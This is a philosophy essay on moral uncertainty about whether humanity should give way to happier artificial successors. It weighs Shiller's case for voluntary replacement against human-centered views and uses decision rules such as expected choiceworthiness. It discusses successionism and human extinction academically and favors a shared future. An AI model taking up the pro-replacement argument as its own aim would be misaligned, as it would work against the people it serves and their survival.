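# Choosing between human-centered and species-neutral value under moral uncertainty

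## The two views and the choice between them

Moral uncertainty is uncertainty about which moral view is true, rather than about ordinary facts. Someone may know exactly how a pig lives and dies on a farm and still not know whether it is wrong to eat the pig. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*, seventeenth-century theologians already disagreed about how to act under such uncertainty. The Jansenists held that a person should avoid any action with even a small chance of being wrong, while the Jesuits allowed an action if the principle permitting it was at least as probable as the principle forbidding it.

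Moral uncertainty also affects the question of who should inhabit the long-term future. Artificial minds might one day live alongside humans or replace them, and these minds could be happier than humans and need fewer resources to stay alive. The species-neutral view holds that equal goods count equally regardless of species or substrate (the physical material a mind runs on, such as neurons or silicon), so humanity could rightly give way to better-off successors. The human-centered view holds that humanity, its members or its continuation has a moral importance that equally happy non-human minds could not replace. A person who finds both views credible may still have to choose which future to favor as a voter, a funder or a builder of AI systems, without knowing which view is right.

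Some people have already made up their minds. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026)

 reports growing momentum for the idea that AIs should succeed humanity, and separates successionists who oppose any human torment or destruction from people with more extreme positions. Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) describes an invite-only symposium on building a "Worthy Successor", an AI so impressive that people would want it to replace them. Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'* quotes the Turing Award winner Richard Sutton, who does not think there is "anything sacred about human DNA". The harder case is the person who feels the pull of that remark and also recoils from it.

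### The argument for replacement

The philosopher Derek Shiller makes the clearest species-neutral case in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017). He assumes that people will be able to create artificial minds that resemble natural ones in every morally relevant way, including consciousness. He also assumes that it will be comparatively easy to leave out the traits that spoil human lives, such as aging, cruelty and desires that nobody could satisfy.

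The moral part starts from a duty few people reject, which is not to improve our own well-being in ways that harm future generations far more than they benefit us, as when one generation burns fuel for profit and its descendants suffer the resulting warming. Shiller calls this the Future Nonmaleficence Principle. Its counterpart, the Future Beneficence Principle, requires people to greatly improve the well-being of future generations when they can do so by sacrificing comparatively little, even if their choice changes who comes to exist.

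Shiller thinks it is hard to accept a duty not to harm while refusing a duty to benefit. Large policies change who meets whom and which children they have, so most of the people who live in a warmed world would not have existed otherwise, and the policy leaves no particular one of them worse off. A rule against harming the far future must then be a rule against choosing a lower overall level of well-being over a higher one, which is already close to a rule in favor of choosing the higher. Shiller adds that nearly every large policy does some distant harm along with its good, and that a ban on harm without counting benefits would rule out most of them.

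Shiller argues that resources are finite, and that the land, energy and materials that support human lives could support better artificial ones. Shiller concludes that once such lives are possible, humanity should engineer its own extinction and pass the resources on.

The conclusion is milder than it sounds. Shiller rules out force and suicide, and imagines each human generation being smaller than the last and living alongside artificial progeny. The paper leaves open whether replacement is an obligation or merely "the good and decent thing". It also allows for small communities of humans for the sake of diversity, because if preserving a species has value, a token number of members is probably enough to secure that value.

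Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, illustrate how large the gain might be by imagining an energy budget that could sustain either one human for a month or ten digital minds for a year. That is 120 months of digital life against one month of human life, without counting any difference in happiness. *Eigenism* (2026) draws the same implication from utilitarianism, the theory that one should maximize total well-being, and treats it as a reason to look for a different ethics. Shiller's own argument assumes less than utilitarianism does. It requires only the beneficence principle and the claim that nothing irreplaceable disappears with the humans.

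Two steps in the argument seem open to objection. The first is the assumption that the present generation would sacrifice little, which the principle requires. People who care a great deal about having human descendants may not consider the sacrifice small. The second is the claim about irreplaceability, where the human-centered view begins.

### Four human-centered claims

Some opponents of succession concede that they could not defend a definition of value that refers specifically to biological humans. They argue from family instead. Hardly anyone would agree to have their relatives sterilized so that smarter, kinder and happier strangers could replace them, and hardly anyone thinks this refusal comes from a mistake about how happy the strangers would be. These opponents feel the same way about their species. They can still welcome slow change in which each generation endorses the next,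 much as they accept their own descent from apes.

The human-centered view takes at least four forms. A person might hold that humanity has final value, that humans may favor their own kind, that nobody may displace existing people, or that people who already exist take priority. Someone can accept one of these claims and reject the rest.

Something has final value if it is valuable for its own sake. Frick (2017), in *On the survival of humanity*, defends the idea that sustaining humanity is the fitting response to this kind of value. Fanciullo compares humanity to wonders of nature, great works of art and cultures, which people want to survive without wanting as many of them as possible. Because humans die, unlike most statues, Finneron-Burns compares humanity to a forest in *‘Humanity’*, a paper on what the word means. Cherishing a forest gives people a reason to plant new trees in it,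 but not to plant more forests.

Frick thinks humanity is special because of capacities such as language, moral reasoning and art, but successors might have all of them. Finneron-Burns raises this problem and answers it by defining humanity as human bodies together with reason, culture and flourishing. On that definition, replacement by AI ends humanity even if the machines can do everything humans can. To explain why the bodies matter, Finneron-Burns appeals to the philosopher Bernard Williams's idea that it matters to us that our species thinks and paints, even if it may make no difference to the cosmos which species does.

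That answer replaces a claim about final value with one about partiality, that humans may favor their own kind as parents favor their own children. Shiller regards such attachments as a source of bias, like favoritism toward one's own race or sex. Shulman and Bostrom raise the same worry, and add that if the favoritism rests on shared social life, it will extend to AI advisers and assistants, whom people may then favor over human strangers on the other side of the world. Despite these objections, the family comparison supports some favoritism, but it gives much less guidance on how much is acceptable when the alternative is an enormous number of better lives.

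A constraint against displacing people is different because it concerns what one may do to people, not how good the resulting world is. Someone who accepts it thinks it is wrong to take people's homes, resources or lives to benefit successors, however large the benefit. Many deontological theories, which judge acts by duties and prohibitions, include constraints of this kind. Shulman and Bostrom observe that such theories often treat giving away one's own possessions as admirable but optional, and giving away other people's as forbidden.

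The view that existing people take priority goes back to a slogan of the philosopher Jan Narveson: "morality is about making people happy, not making happy people." If we have duties only to existing people, we have no duty to create successors, and we have a duty not to create them if they would harm existing people. The strict version of this view is hard to accept because it also removes any reason to limit climate change for the sake of people not yet born. A weaker version gives existing people extra weight but still counts everyone else.

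Shiller's gentle extinction shows how much these claims differ. Suppose everyone freely chooses to have few children or none, and the last humans die old and content among their artificial heirs. Torres (2025) reports in *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction* that Narveson saw nothing bad in a voluntary end of this kind. A constraint against displacement doesn't rule it out either, since nobody displaces anyone. Someone who believes in humanity's final value would still consider it a great loss, and so would many people who feel a special loyalty to their species. Anyone who claims to hold "the human-centered view" should be able to say which claim they mean.

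### Moral uncertainty, factual uncertainty and disagreement

Two people might hesitate over replacing humanity with machines for different reasons. Ana is sure that the species-neutral view is true but doubts that any machine could feel pleasure. Ben is sure that the successors would be conscious and happy, but cannot decide whether their happiness could make up for the end of humanity. Only Ben is morally uncertain, so a convincing science of consciousness would settle Ana's question but not Ben's.

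Ana's doubt still matters a great deal, because a species-neutral view gives no support to replacing humans with minds that feel nothing, at least if well-being requires experience. *AI Successors Worth Creating?*, a commentary on a proposal to prepare artificial successors as insurance against human extinction, asks whether you would extend your life by years of sleepwalking, unaware of everything you did, if you could gain encyclopedic knowledge or a master's skill at chess along the way. It suggests that few people would, and that a world of brilliant but unconscious machines seems to have doubtful value for the same reason. Replacing happy humans with such machines would end lives that contain something good and put nothing good in their place, so a convinced believer in species neutrality should oppose it as firmly as anyone else.

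Shulman and Bostrom note that some accounts of moral status do not require consciousness, and a few philosophers take seriously the idea that an unconscious agent with goals of its own could matter morally. Someone can therefore be uncertain both about whether an agent feels anything, which is partly a factual question, and about whether feeling matters, which is a moral one.

Shiller's list of ways to resist the argument divides in the same way. A skeptic can deny that artificial minds are possible, or that we could ever recognize them. Better science could overturn that position, which Shiller says "leaves the moral question untouched". A skeptic can also object on moral grounds, holding that human value is irreplaceable or that we owe little to future generations, and no discovery about machines would refute those objections.

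Disagreement between people is different from moral uncertainty, which one person can have alone. Two people can disagree even when each is completely certain. *Why They Disagree* (2025), an analysis of public arguments about AI risk, finds that the dispute over whether advanced AI is humanity's protector or its successor mixes opposing forecasts with opposing evaluations. Some speakers expect AI to save people from war and disease. Others take comfort in the idea that machines could carry Earth's life and legacy into space, though only people who think a legacy is enough would find this comforting.

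Some of the apparent agreement exists only because people use "humanity" in different senses. Torres points out that Nick Bostrom has defined it as "Earth-originating intelligent life", which includes artificial successors as well as *Homo sapiens*. Two people can therefore both say that human extinction would be terrible, even if one of them is working to replace *Homo sapiens* with artificial successors and the other dreads that outcome. In this report, "humans" means members of *Homo sapiens*.

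The distinction has practical consequences. Shulman and Bostrom favor a compromise between humans and digital minds on several separate grounds, including hedging against moral error, respect for a plurality of moral views, and realpolitik. Even a sole ruler of the world would have reason to hedge if unsure what is right, whereas a party with no moral doubts would have a realpolitik reason to compromise if its opponents were strong enough to cause trouble. A shift in the balance of power might quickly remove the realpolitik reason, but the reason to hedge would stay as strong as before.

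### The three-futures case

A credence is a degree of belief between 0 and 1. Let p be Ben's credence in the human-centered view. If he thinks the two views are the only possibilities, his credence in the species-neutral view is 1 − p. Choiceworthiness is how strongly a moral view favors an option, counting all the view's reasons. The term is deliberately broader than "goodness" because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, it can cover considerations that depend on who is acting. A human's loyalty to humans is one such consideration.

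Ben has three options, adapted from Shulman and Bostrom: all resources go to humans, all go to successors, or successors get 99.99% and humans keep 0.01%. To set aside factual doubts, we assume that the successors are conscious, happy and far better than humans at turning resources into well-being. Each view has its own scale of choiceworthiness, from 0 for the worst future on that view to 100 for the best.

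| Future | Human-centered scale | Species-neutral scale |
|---|---:|---:|
| Humans only (100% to humans) | 100 | 0 |
| Shared (99.99% to successors, 0.01% to humans) | 90 | 99.99 |
| Successors only (100% to successors) | 0 | 100 |

The middle row comes from Shulman and Bostrom. They judge the shared future to be about 99.99% as good as the best one for a total utilitarian, and think it "may" be at least 90% as desirable as the best one from an ordinary human perspective, given how rich the future could be. The zeros are stipulated. On the species-neutral scale, 0 means only that a purely human future ranks last of the three, not that it would be worthless.

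That stipulation turns out to be harmless on the species-neutral side. Write S for the value of giving everything to successors and H for the lower value of giving everything to humans. If value rises in proportion to resources, the shared future is worth 0.9999S + 0.0001H. Its position between the bottom and the top of the scale is

(0.9999S + 0.0001H − H) / (S − H) = 0.9999,

whatever H happens to be, so the score of 99.99 stands.

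The human-centered score of 90 is more fragile because it assumes that, on that view, a future without humans has no value. Someone who thinks such a future would be half as good as a purely human one, and still rates sharing at 90% of the best, should put sharing at 80 on the rescaled column, since it lies 40 points up a 50-point range. Someone who gives sharing the same rating but thinks the loss of humanity would be as bad as its survival is good should put sharing at 95. The fixed figure of 90 is a convenience, and someone who believes in an absolute constraint may object to using any number.

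Ben cannot add the two columns together until he has some way to compare their scales. Each column shows only how far apart the three futures are in value according to one view. Moving from humans only to the shared future loses 10 points in one column and gains 99.99 in the other, but this doesn't establish that the gain outweighs the loss. For all the table shows, a human-centered point could be worth a thousandth of a species-neutral point or a thousand of them.

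Ben can still see why the shared future is attractive, since it scores near the top on both views. But sharing may be impossible, perhaps because no institution could protect a small human minority from far more numerous successors for very long. Ben would then have to choose between the other two futures. The humans-only future scores 100 on the human-centered view and 0 on the species-neutral view, and the successors-only future scores the reverse. Whichever he picks is the worse option on a view he thinks might be true.

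## Following the likeliest view or weighing both

Ben could say that he ought to do what the true moral view recommends, regardless of his doubts about which view is true. Several philosophers hold roughly this position. If they are right, Ben needs to understand ethics better, and a method for deciding under moral uncertainty is no use to him.

### The case against hedging

Almost everyone hedges against factual risks. *Running Risks Morally* (Weatherson 2014) describes Carla, who is baking a cake for a fundraiser and reaches for an unmarked bottle of syrup. She is fairly sure it contains sweetener, but she recently had arsenic in a similar bottle. She should obviously leave the syrup out. Martha, choosing between steak and tofu, has read the arguments about eating animals and concluded that steak is permissible, though she isn't certain. It may seem that she should order the tofu for the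 same reason that Carla should leave out the syrup.

Weatherson rejects the comparison because Carla risks killing people whose importance she doesn't doubt, whereas Martha knows what happened to the cow. If Martha is right about steak, she does nothing wrong by eating it and isn't even reckless. Ben resembles Martha because he has no factual doubts in the three-futures case.

Weatherson admits that this position isn't intuitive, and supports it partly by showing how hard it is to state the rule that Martha would be breaking. Suppose the rule is that it's wrong to choose an option that might be wrong when another is certainly permissible. If Martha accepts the rule, she can reason that because steak might be wrong and tofu certainly isn't, steak is wrong. Her slight doubt has become certainty without any new evidence about animals. This is a good objection to that rule, but Ben doesn't need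 the rule. None of his options is certainly permissible, because each of his three futures falls short of the best on at least one view.

Another objection to hedging concerns motives. The philosopher Michael Smith argued that good people care about honesty, justice and the welfare of their children, and that caring only about doing the right thing, whatever that turns out to be, is a kind of fetish. Weatherson thinks that people who hedge morally must have this motive. Hedden, in *Does MITE Make Right?*, agrees, but applies the objection only to hedging, because he sees nothing unhealthy in continuing to think through a moral question. Something does seem off about Ben if he keeps a little of the future for humans to reduce his own expected wrongdoing rather than for their sake.

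Harman (2015) argues in *The Irrelevance of Moral Uncertainty* that a person's moral beliefs usually make no difference to what she should do. In one example, Anne gives her dying husband what she has every reason to believe is a cure, but it turns out to be poison. She isn't to blame, because she did what she should have done given her beliefs. If moral beliefs worked the same way, a person who acted on a false moral view she was certain of would also have done what she should, and so would not be to blame. Harman holds that such people are to blame.

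One of Harman's examples is Bob, who has promised to teach his daughter to drive, as he taught her twin brother. After listening to some speeches, he is 10% confident that teaching a woman to drive is a grave moral wrong. If the wrong would be grave enough, hedging requires Bob to break his promise. Harman thinks that he should teach her anyway, and that she could reasonably resent him for refusing on these grounds.

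The example could count against Ben whichever view is true. Shiller regards favoritism toward one's own species as a bias. If that is true, reserving resources for humans in case the favoritism is justified looks rather like Bob's refusal. But if humanity is irreplaceable, giving nearly everything to successors because of a clever argument looks just as bad.

Hedden tentatively raises a more general doubt about whether we need a sense of "ought" that depends on people's moral beliefs. We need one that depends on their factual beliefs because facts are often out of reach, advice has to be usable, and ignorance of the facts excuses people. These reasons may not extend to moral ignorance. Moral truths may be knowable by reflection alone, in which case anyone could in principle discover them. A person who wants guidance can reflect further, and it is controversial whether moral ignorance excuses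 anyone.

The claim about reach seems the weakest of these. An engineer with all the measurements for a bridge can work out its strength by calculation alone. If she is unsure of her calculation and has to build today, she should still add a safety margin.

### A compromise that neither view ranks first

The main reply to these critics is an example with almost the same structure as the three-futures case. In *Moral Uncertainty*, MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020) imagine a doctor, Susan, who has one vial of a drug and two dying patients, a human named Anne and a chimpanzee named Charlotte. Giving Anne the whole vial would leave her alive at half her healthy level of welfare, while giving it to Charlotte would cure her completely. If Susan splits the vial, both survive at slightly under half. Susan thinks chimpanzee welfare is equally likely to have no moral value or the same moral value as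 human welfare.

| Susan's choice | Only human welfare counts | Chimpanzee welfare counts equally |
|---|---:|---:|
| All to Anne | 50 | 50 |
| Split | 49 | 98 |
| All to Charlotte | 0 | 100 |

Splitting the drug is slightly wrong on both views, but MacAskill and colleagues think Susan would be reckless to do anything else, because each alternative carries a 50% risk of a severe wrong. She can conclude that she ought to split the drug without changing her mind about ethics. If "ought" had only one meaning here, that conclusion would contradict both of the views she takes seriously. MacAskill and colleagues infer that what the true moral view recommends is a separate question from what a conscientious person should do without knowing which view is true.

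A determined critic can deny that Susan should split the drug, but denying that Ben should share has a consequence that is hard to accept. If only the moral truth matters, and the two views are the only candidates, Ben knows that sharing is a mistake, since each view ranks some other future higher. He knows that he should choose one of the extremes but has no idea which. MacAskill (2014) makes a related complaint in *Normative Uncertainty*, that a principle gives little guidance if people can rarely know what it requires.

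The objection about motives is easier to answer. MacAskill and colleagues think it presents a false choice, because a good person can care both about doing right and about the things that make actions right. Someone who didn't care about rightness would have no reason to change her other concerns when she discovered they were mistaken. In *Moral uncertainty and fetishistic motivation*, Sepielli (2016) argues that hedging doesn't require the suspect motive, that the motive isn't bad, and that the quality of people's motives doesn't settle what they ought to do. The last point seems decisive, since sharing the future could be the right choice for Ben even if he did it out of vanity.

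Harman's argument from blame is harder to dismiss, because some people do hold vile views with complete sincerity. In *How moral uncertaintism can be both true and interesting*, Sepielli (2017) develops one response, which is to replace the credences a person has with the credences she ought to have given her evidence. Bob's 10% would then carry no weight if the speeches gave him no good reason for it. Sepielli describes hedging on this basis as a person's "best try" at doing what she has objective reason to do. MacAskill and colleagues add that we can judge whether people act consistently with their moral beliefs and separately judge whether those beliefs are any good, so a sincere fanatic could pass the first test and fail the second.

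Given these answers, Ben has to ask whether his evidence supports taking both views seriously, not just whether he does. But able philosophers defend each view with arguments he cannot easily refute, so his position is very different from Bob's.

### My Favorite Theory

If uncertainty matters, Ben could still respond with a simple rule called My Favorite Theory, which is to act on the moral view he thinks most likely to be right. Gustafsson and Torpman defended this rule in *In Defence of My Favourite Theory* (2014). In *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory*, Gustafsson (2022) says it captures what many people already do when they call themselves Kantians or utilitarians and try to live accordingly. People who follow the rule also don't have to compare amounts of value across moral views.

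In the three-futures case, Ben follows this rule by giving everything to humans if p is above 0.5 and everything to successors if p is below 0.5. He never shares, because neither view ranks sharing first. If his credence fell from 0.51 to 0.49, he would switch from giving humans everything to giving successors everything, even though sharing scores at least 90 on both scales.

The standard objection to the rule is that it ignores how much is at stake. Hedden gives the example of someone who is 51% confident that having an abortion would be slightly better than not having one, and 49% confident that it would be monstrous. Following the likelier view seems foolhardy here. Gustafsson replies that the objection works only if we can say whether one moral view has more at stake than another, which defenders of the rule deny. Moral theories usually give no way to convert their units into those of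 their rivals. This reply is fair, and it also applies to the two columns of Ben's table.

A more awkward problem is that the verdict depends on how Ben counts views. Suppose he has a credence of 0.6 in the human-centered view and 0.4 in the species-neutral view, so he chooses the humans-only future. But the human-centered view covers several claims, and Ben realizes that his credence is 0.25 in humanity's final value, 0.2 in partiality toward humans and 0.15 in priority for existing people. Assume that each of these claims ranks the humans-only future first. If he counts them as separate views, the species-neutral view is the likeliest, at 0.4, and he gives everything to successors.

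Then Ben notices that his species-neutral credence is also divided, with 0.2 in a theory that adds up well-being and 0.2 in one that gives extra weight to the worst off. The view that humanity has final value is now the likeliest, at 0.25, so everything goes back to humans. His confidence that humans have a special claim has not changed at any point.

Under Gustafsson's principle, two theories count as versions of the same theory only if you are certain you will never face a choice in which they prescribe different actions. Ben's human-centered claims probably fail this test because they disagree about cases such as Shiller's voluntary extinction. His two species-neutral theories probably fail it too. If he followed the principle, Ben would count all five separately and choose humans only.

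Critics find this way of counting arbitrary, and Gustafsson answers with a dilemma. If they think people should choose the option most likely to be right, that rule can lead people through a series of choices that leaves them worse off by their own standards. If they think some theories naturally belong together, then there is a correct way to group them, and My Favorite Theory can use it. This may save My Favorite Theory from inconsistency, but Ben still has to find the correct grouping, and the future of humanity would depend on whether he had found it. Choosing the option most likely to be right wouldn't lead him to share either, because neither of his views makes sharing the best option.

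Gustafsson has since turned against My Favorite Theory for a different reason, which involves people who expect to learn something about morality. Ben's case illustrates the problem well. Say that he starts with p = 0.5 and knows that a new argument will soon raise his credence in one of the views to 0.6, though he can't predict which one. Under My Favorite Theory he will give everything to whichever side the argument supports. If the human-centered view is true, there is a 60% chance that the argument will support it, so on the human-centered scale his policy has an expected score of

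0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 0 = 60.

Always sharing scores 90. If the species-neutral view is true, following the argument again has an expected score of 60, and sharing scores 99.99. Ben can therefore work out in advance that sharing is better than following his favorite view, by the standards of both views.

This calculation never adds points from different scales, so defenders of My Favorite Theory can't dismiss it by saying that comparisons between the scales are meaningless. Gustafsson's example has the same form. A person learns which of two theories a new argument supports, and then chooses once between two options. One is worth 5 on that theory and 1 on its rival, and the other is worth 4 on both. If the argument will raise her credence in the theory it supports to 0.6, planning to follow that theory has an expected value of 3.4 on each theory, while planning to take the safer option is worth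 4 on each.

In Ben's case, the objection works as long as the new argument leaves his credence in the favored view below 0.9. If the argument were stronger, committing to one side would rank above sharing on the human-centered scale, and the two views would no longer agree about which policy was worse. Ben could also escape the objection by making a plan now and sticking to it, but then he would have to ignore the new argument. Gustafsson thinks a conscientious person wouldn't ignore moral evidence, and it is hard to see why Ben's opinions today should bind him after he has learned more.

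### Maximizing expected choiceworthiness

The main rival to My Favorite Theory is maximizing expected choiceworthiness, which means choosing the option with the highest choiceworthiness averaged over moral views, weighted by credence. For an option A and moral views numbered 1 to n, the expected choiceworthiness is

EC(A) = c₁ × CW₁(A) + c₂ × CW₂(A) + … + cₙ × CWₙ(A),

where c₁ is the person's credence in view 1 and CW₁(A) is the choiceworthiness of A on that view. The arithmetic is the same as for an ordinary gamble, except that moral views take the place of possible states of the world.

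In *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, Mogensen (2023) calls this arguably the dominant approach among philosophers who think moral uncertainty matters, at least where the views have comparable units. Hedden thinks the approach fails but still calls it "the only game in town" for anyone who wants a formal theory.

The average is 50 if Susan gives the whole drug to either Anne or Charlotte, and 73.5 if she splits it. She should split it unless her credence that chimpanzees count equally is below about 2% or above about 96%. The calculation is easy because Anne's welfare has the same value on both of Susan's views, which differ only over whether to add Charlotte's.

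Ben's two scales have no such unit in common. He needs an exchange rate, K, which is the number of points on the human-centered scale that one point on the species-neutral scale is worth. With K in place, the expected choiceworthiness of each future, in human-centered points, is

Humans only: 100p

Shared: 90p + 99.99K(1 − p)

Successors only: 100K(1 − p)

Sharing beats giving everything to successors if 90p + 99.99K(1 − p) is greater than 100K(1 − p), which simplifies to

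90p > 0.01K(1 − p).

The left side is what sharing gains on the human-centered view, and the right side is the hundredth of a point that it loses on the species-neutral view, each weighted by credence. Sharing beats giving everything to humans if 90p + 99.99K(1 − p) is greater than 100p, or

99.99K(1 − p) > 10p.

When p is 0.5, the credences cancel, and sharing wins for any K between about 0.1 and 9,000. The range moves as Ben's credence changes:

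| Credence in the human-centered view (p) | Sharing wins if K is above | and below |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.01 | 0.001 | 91 |
| 0.1 | 0.011 | 1,000 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 9,000 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 81,000 |
| 0.99 | 9.9 | 891,000 |

In every row the upper limit is about 90,000 times the lower one, so even a very rough estimate of K can be enough for Ben to know that he should share. Even someone who is 99% confident in the species-neutral view should share, unless a species-neutral point is worth more than about 91 human-centered points.

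This result doesn't depend much on the doubtful figure of 90 for the shared future. If sharing scored only 50 on the human-centered scale, it would still win at p = 0.5 for any K between about 0.5 and 5,000. The range is this wide mainly because the human share lowers the species-neutral score by only a hundredth of a point, so K has to be enormous before that loss matters.

If sharing is impossible, Ben can no longer be vague about K. Giving everything to humans then beats giving everything to successors if K is below p/(1 − p), which equals 1 when p = 0.5. At that credence, a K of 0.99 would favor humans and a K of 1.01 would favor successors, and it is hard to imagine how Ben could measure K that precisely. Very large values of K cause a separate problem because they let a view with a tiny credence determine the choice. Some philosophers avoid exchange rates by modeling the choice as a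 bargain between the views.

It is hard to know how anyone could find the right K, and Gustafsson suspects that every answer is arbitrary. Gustafsson still gives a limited defense of averaging. If Ben keeps the same K throughout his life, he will never follow a plan that is worse than another available plan on every view he takes seriously. Following My Favorite Theory can't guarantee this. Even an arbitrary exchange rate makes Ben's choices consistent with one another, much as a household can budget sensibly after deciding, somewhat arbitrarily, how much a holiday is worth in home repairs.

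Gustafsson also allows that moral uncertainty may be irrational, and that a rational person would be certain of one view. This wouldn't help Ben, who would still have to work out which view that is.

### Acting as if both things matter

Mogensen observes that someone who averages over theories of value will mostly behave as if she were certain of a single pluralist theory, one that recognizes several basic kinds of value. Ben's formula shows why. For any future, he multiplies its human-centered score by p and its species-neutral score by K(1 − p), then adds the results. A pluralist who was sure that human survival and impartial well-being both mattered, and who gave them those weights, would do the same calculation and make the same choice.

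Someone with some credence in human-centered value will therefore choose as if she gave some weight to human survival. Suppose she is 90% confident that species makes no moral difference, and set K at 1. She should be willing to give up as many as 10 points on the species-neutral scale, a tenth of its range, to get the shared future instead of the successors-only future, because a loss of 10 points at a credence of 0.9 equals a gain of 90 points at a credence of 0.1. By sharing, she gives up only a hundredth of a point. Her choices would make her seem to value humanity for its own sake, although she thinks it very unlikely that she should.

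Unlike a pluralist who is already certain, Ben might have reason to spend resources on evidence about which moral theory is true. New arguments will also change Ben's weights, because they change p, while the pluralist's weights stay fixed.

The resemblance also lets Mogensen predict some effects of averaging before anyone settles on exact credences. The range of plausible moral theories is often lopsided. For example, Mogensen knows of no plausible view on which inequality is good in itself, while some plausible views treat it as bad and others as neutral. If a person gives any credence to the views on which it is bad, no opposing view cancels them out. She will therefore act as if inequality were at least slightly bad, even if she is fairly confident that only total well-being matters.

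Population ethics supplies a more exact example. According to total utilitarianism, adding a person with well-being w makes the world better by w. According to critical-level utilitarianism, it makes the world better by w − c, where c is a positive threshold that a life has to exceed before adding it counts as an improvement. With credence q in total utilitarianism and the remaining credence in the critical-level theory, and with both measuring well-being in the same units, the average is

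qw + (1 − q)(w − c) = w − (1 − q)c.

The person acts as if she were certain of a critical-level theory whose threshold is (1 − q)c rather than c, where q is her confidence in total utilitarianism. If she is 80% confident in total utilitarianism and c is 10, the threshold is 2. Mogensen finds this "somewhat disturbing", because on the most plausible way of setting a positive threshold, most lives fall well below it. Even a modest credence in the critical-level theory could then make adding more people look less attractive, or bad. Average utilitarianism, which ranks worlds by average well-being, might make adding people look better if there are enough badly off beings elsewhere, though how much better depends on another exchange rate.

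Views about humanity seem lopsided as well. A human-centered view gives extra weight to being human, while a species-neutral view gives none. To cancel that extra weight, Ben would need a plausible view on which being human counts against someone. Some writers think the world would be better without us. Mogensen cites Paul Taylor, who imagined the rest of the living world greeting our extinction with a "hearty 'Good riddance!'", and Todd May, who points to the suffering that people inflict on animals. But they object to what humans do, and the same objection would apply to successors who treated animals as badly. David Benatar's view that it would be better if there were no more conscious life counts against happy machines as much as against people. So however confident Ben is in the species-neutral view, averaging should leave him with at least a slight preference for keeping some humans,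 other things being equal.

The view that moral status comes in degrees is one serious candidate for a view that leans the other way. Mogensen notes that many philosophers hold it, and it means the same benefit can matter more for one being than for another. People usually use this idea to rank humans above mice, but someone who accepts it might also have to rank sufficiently advanced successors above humans. If Ben gives that possibility any credence, he can't tell which way the average leans until he has put all three views on a common scale.

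## Comparing amounts of value across the two views

Ben can't average the two views without K, the exchange rate between their scales. So far he has only tried different values for K. Some philosophers think K has no correct value.

Their main argument starts from what a score means. The 90 in Ben's table means that, on the human-centered view, sharing is exactly as choiceworthy as a gamble with a 90% chance of the humans-only future and a 10% chance of the successors-only future. The 99.99 in the species-neutral column describes a similar gamble. Gambles like these fix only the relative spacing of a view's scores. As MacAskill explains, multiplying all the scores by the same positive number, or adding the same amount to each, gives an equally accurate set. Ben could therefore multiply the species-neutral column by 1,000 without misdescribing the view. At p = 0.5, this would turn a tie between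 humans only and successors only into an overwhelming case for successors.

MacAskill and colleagues call this the arbitrary unit argument. They list Gustafsson, Torpman, Gracely ("On the Noncomparability of Judgments Made by Different Ethical Theories") and perhaps Hedden among the skeptics. If the skeptics are right, the two views are incomparable, meaning there is no fact about which has more at stake in Ben's choice, and more reflection wouldn't help him find K.

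But the argument would rule out comparisons people make all the time. It seems obvious that killing animals is much more wrong if they have rights like ours than if they don't. We also understand the claim that Laura used to think stealing from big corporations was mildly wrong and now thinks it's outrageous. A skeptic could reply that Laura has only moved stealing down her ranking of acts, below lying, say. But MacAskill and colleagues point out that rankings alone wouldn't explain why it seems sensible to avoid factory-farmed chicken on a modest suspicion that animals have rights. That reasoning depends on how bad eating the chicken might be. So some comparisons seem possible, and Ben has to find out whether his is.

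### Anchoring both views to a human life

Comparisons are easiest between views that differ in one respect. MacAskill and colleagues compare a utilitarianism that counts only humans with one that counts every sentient creature. If a world contains 100 humans and 800 animals, and the broader theory values an animal's life at half a human's, the world is worth 100 on the humans-only theory and 500 on the broader one. A human life can be the common unit because someone who converts to the broader theory doesn't have to think that humans matter less than before. She has found more value in the world.

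Ben can try the same thing. Suppose that successors' lives are as good as human lives and that the same resources support 120 times as many of them, as in Shulman and Bostrom's energy example. If the humans-only future contains N lives, replacing it with the successors-only future raises the total from N to 120N on the species-neutral view, so the 100 points on that scale are worth 119N human lives. If each human life counted equally on the human-centered view and successors' lives counted for nothing, the 100 points on its scale would be worth N human lives, and K would be 119.

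But the human-centered view in the three-futures case doesn't value human lives equally. The first 0.01% of resources raises its score from 0 to 90, and the other 99.99% adds only 10 points. If the number of humans is proportional to the resources they have, this view values a life in the small community about 90,000 times as much as one of the additional lives. If we anchor on a life in the small community, K is about 1.07 million, and at p = 0.5 Ben would give everything to successors. If we anchor on one of the additional lives, K is about 12, and at the same p he would share.

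Oddly, humanity does worst when Ben anchors on the human lives that matter most, because equating one of those lives with an ordinary life on the species-neutral scale makes all the values on the human-centered scale small by comparison.

The same difficulty arises between more familiar theories. Prioritarianism gives more weight to benefits for people who are worse off. MacAskill and colleagues model it by taking the square root of each person's years of life, while utilitarianism counts the years themselves. Giving nine more years to a 16-year-old adds 1 prioritarian unit, because the square root rises from 4 to 5. Giving nine more years to a 64-year-old adds only about 0.54. Both theories agree that giving nine years each to two people of the same age is twice as good as giving nine years to one. Sepielli once proposed using such agreements about proportions to fix the unit, by setting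 the value of the benefit to one person equal on both theories. He later withdrew the proposal because it gives inconsistent results. A prioritarian unit would be worth 9 years if the people are 16 and about 17 years if they are 64.

Ben also has to ask why he finds species neutrality plausible. Suppose he used to think a human life was worth ten successors' lives because humans share a special bond, and he is now drawn to the idea that the lives are equal. He might conclude that the bond adds nothing, so a human life falls from 10 to 1. Or he might conclude that successors share the bond because they are humanity's descendants, so a successor's life rises from 1 to 10. Both conclusions rank futures the same way, but ten times as much is at stake under the second.

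MacAskill and colleagues give a parallel example about family and strangers. They call a theory an amplified version of another if it has the same proportions but larger differences throughout. They suggest that a person's reason for changing her mind indicates which version she should find more credible. If Shiller's comparison between species loyalty and racial bias persuaded Ben, he should mostly believe that the bond adds nothing. If he was instead persuaded by thinking of successors as children, that would support the amplified version, and K would be ten times as high.

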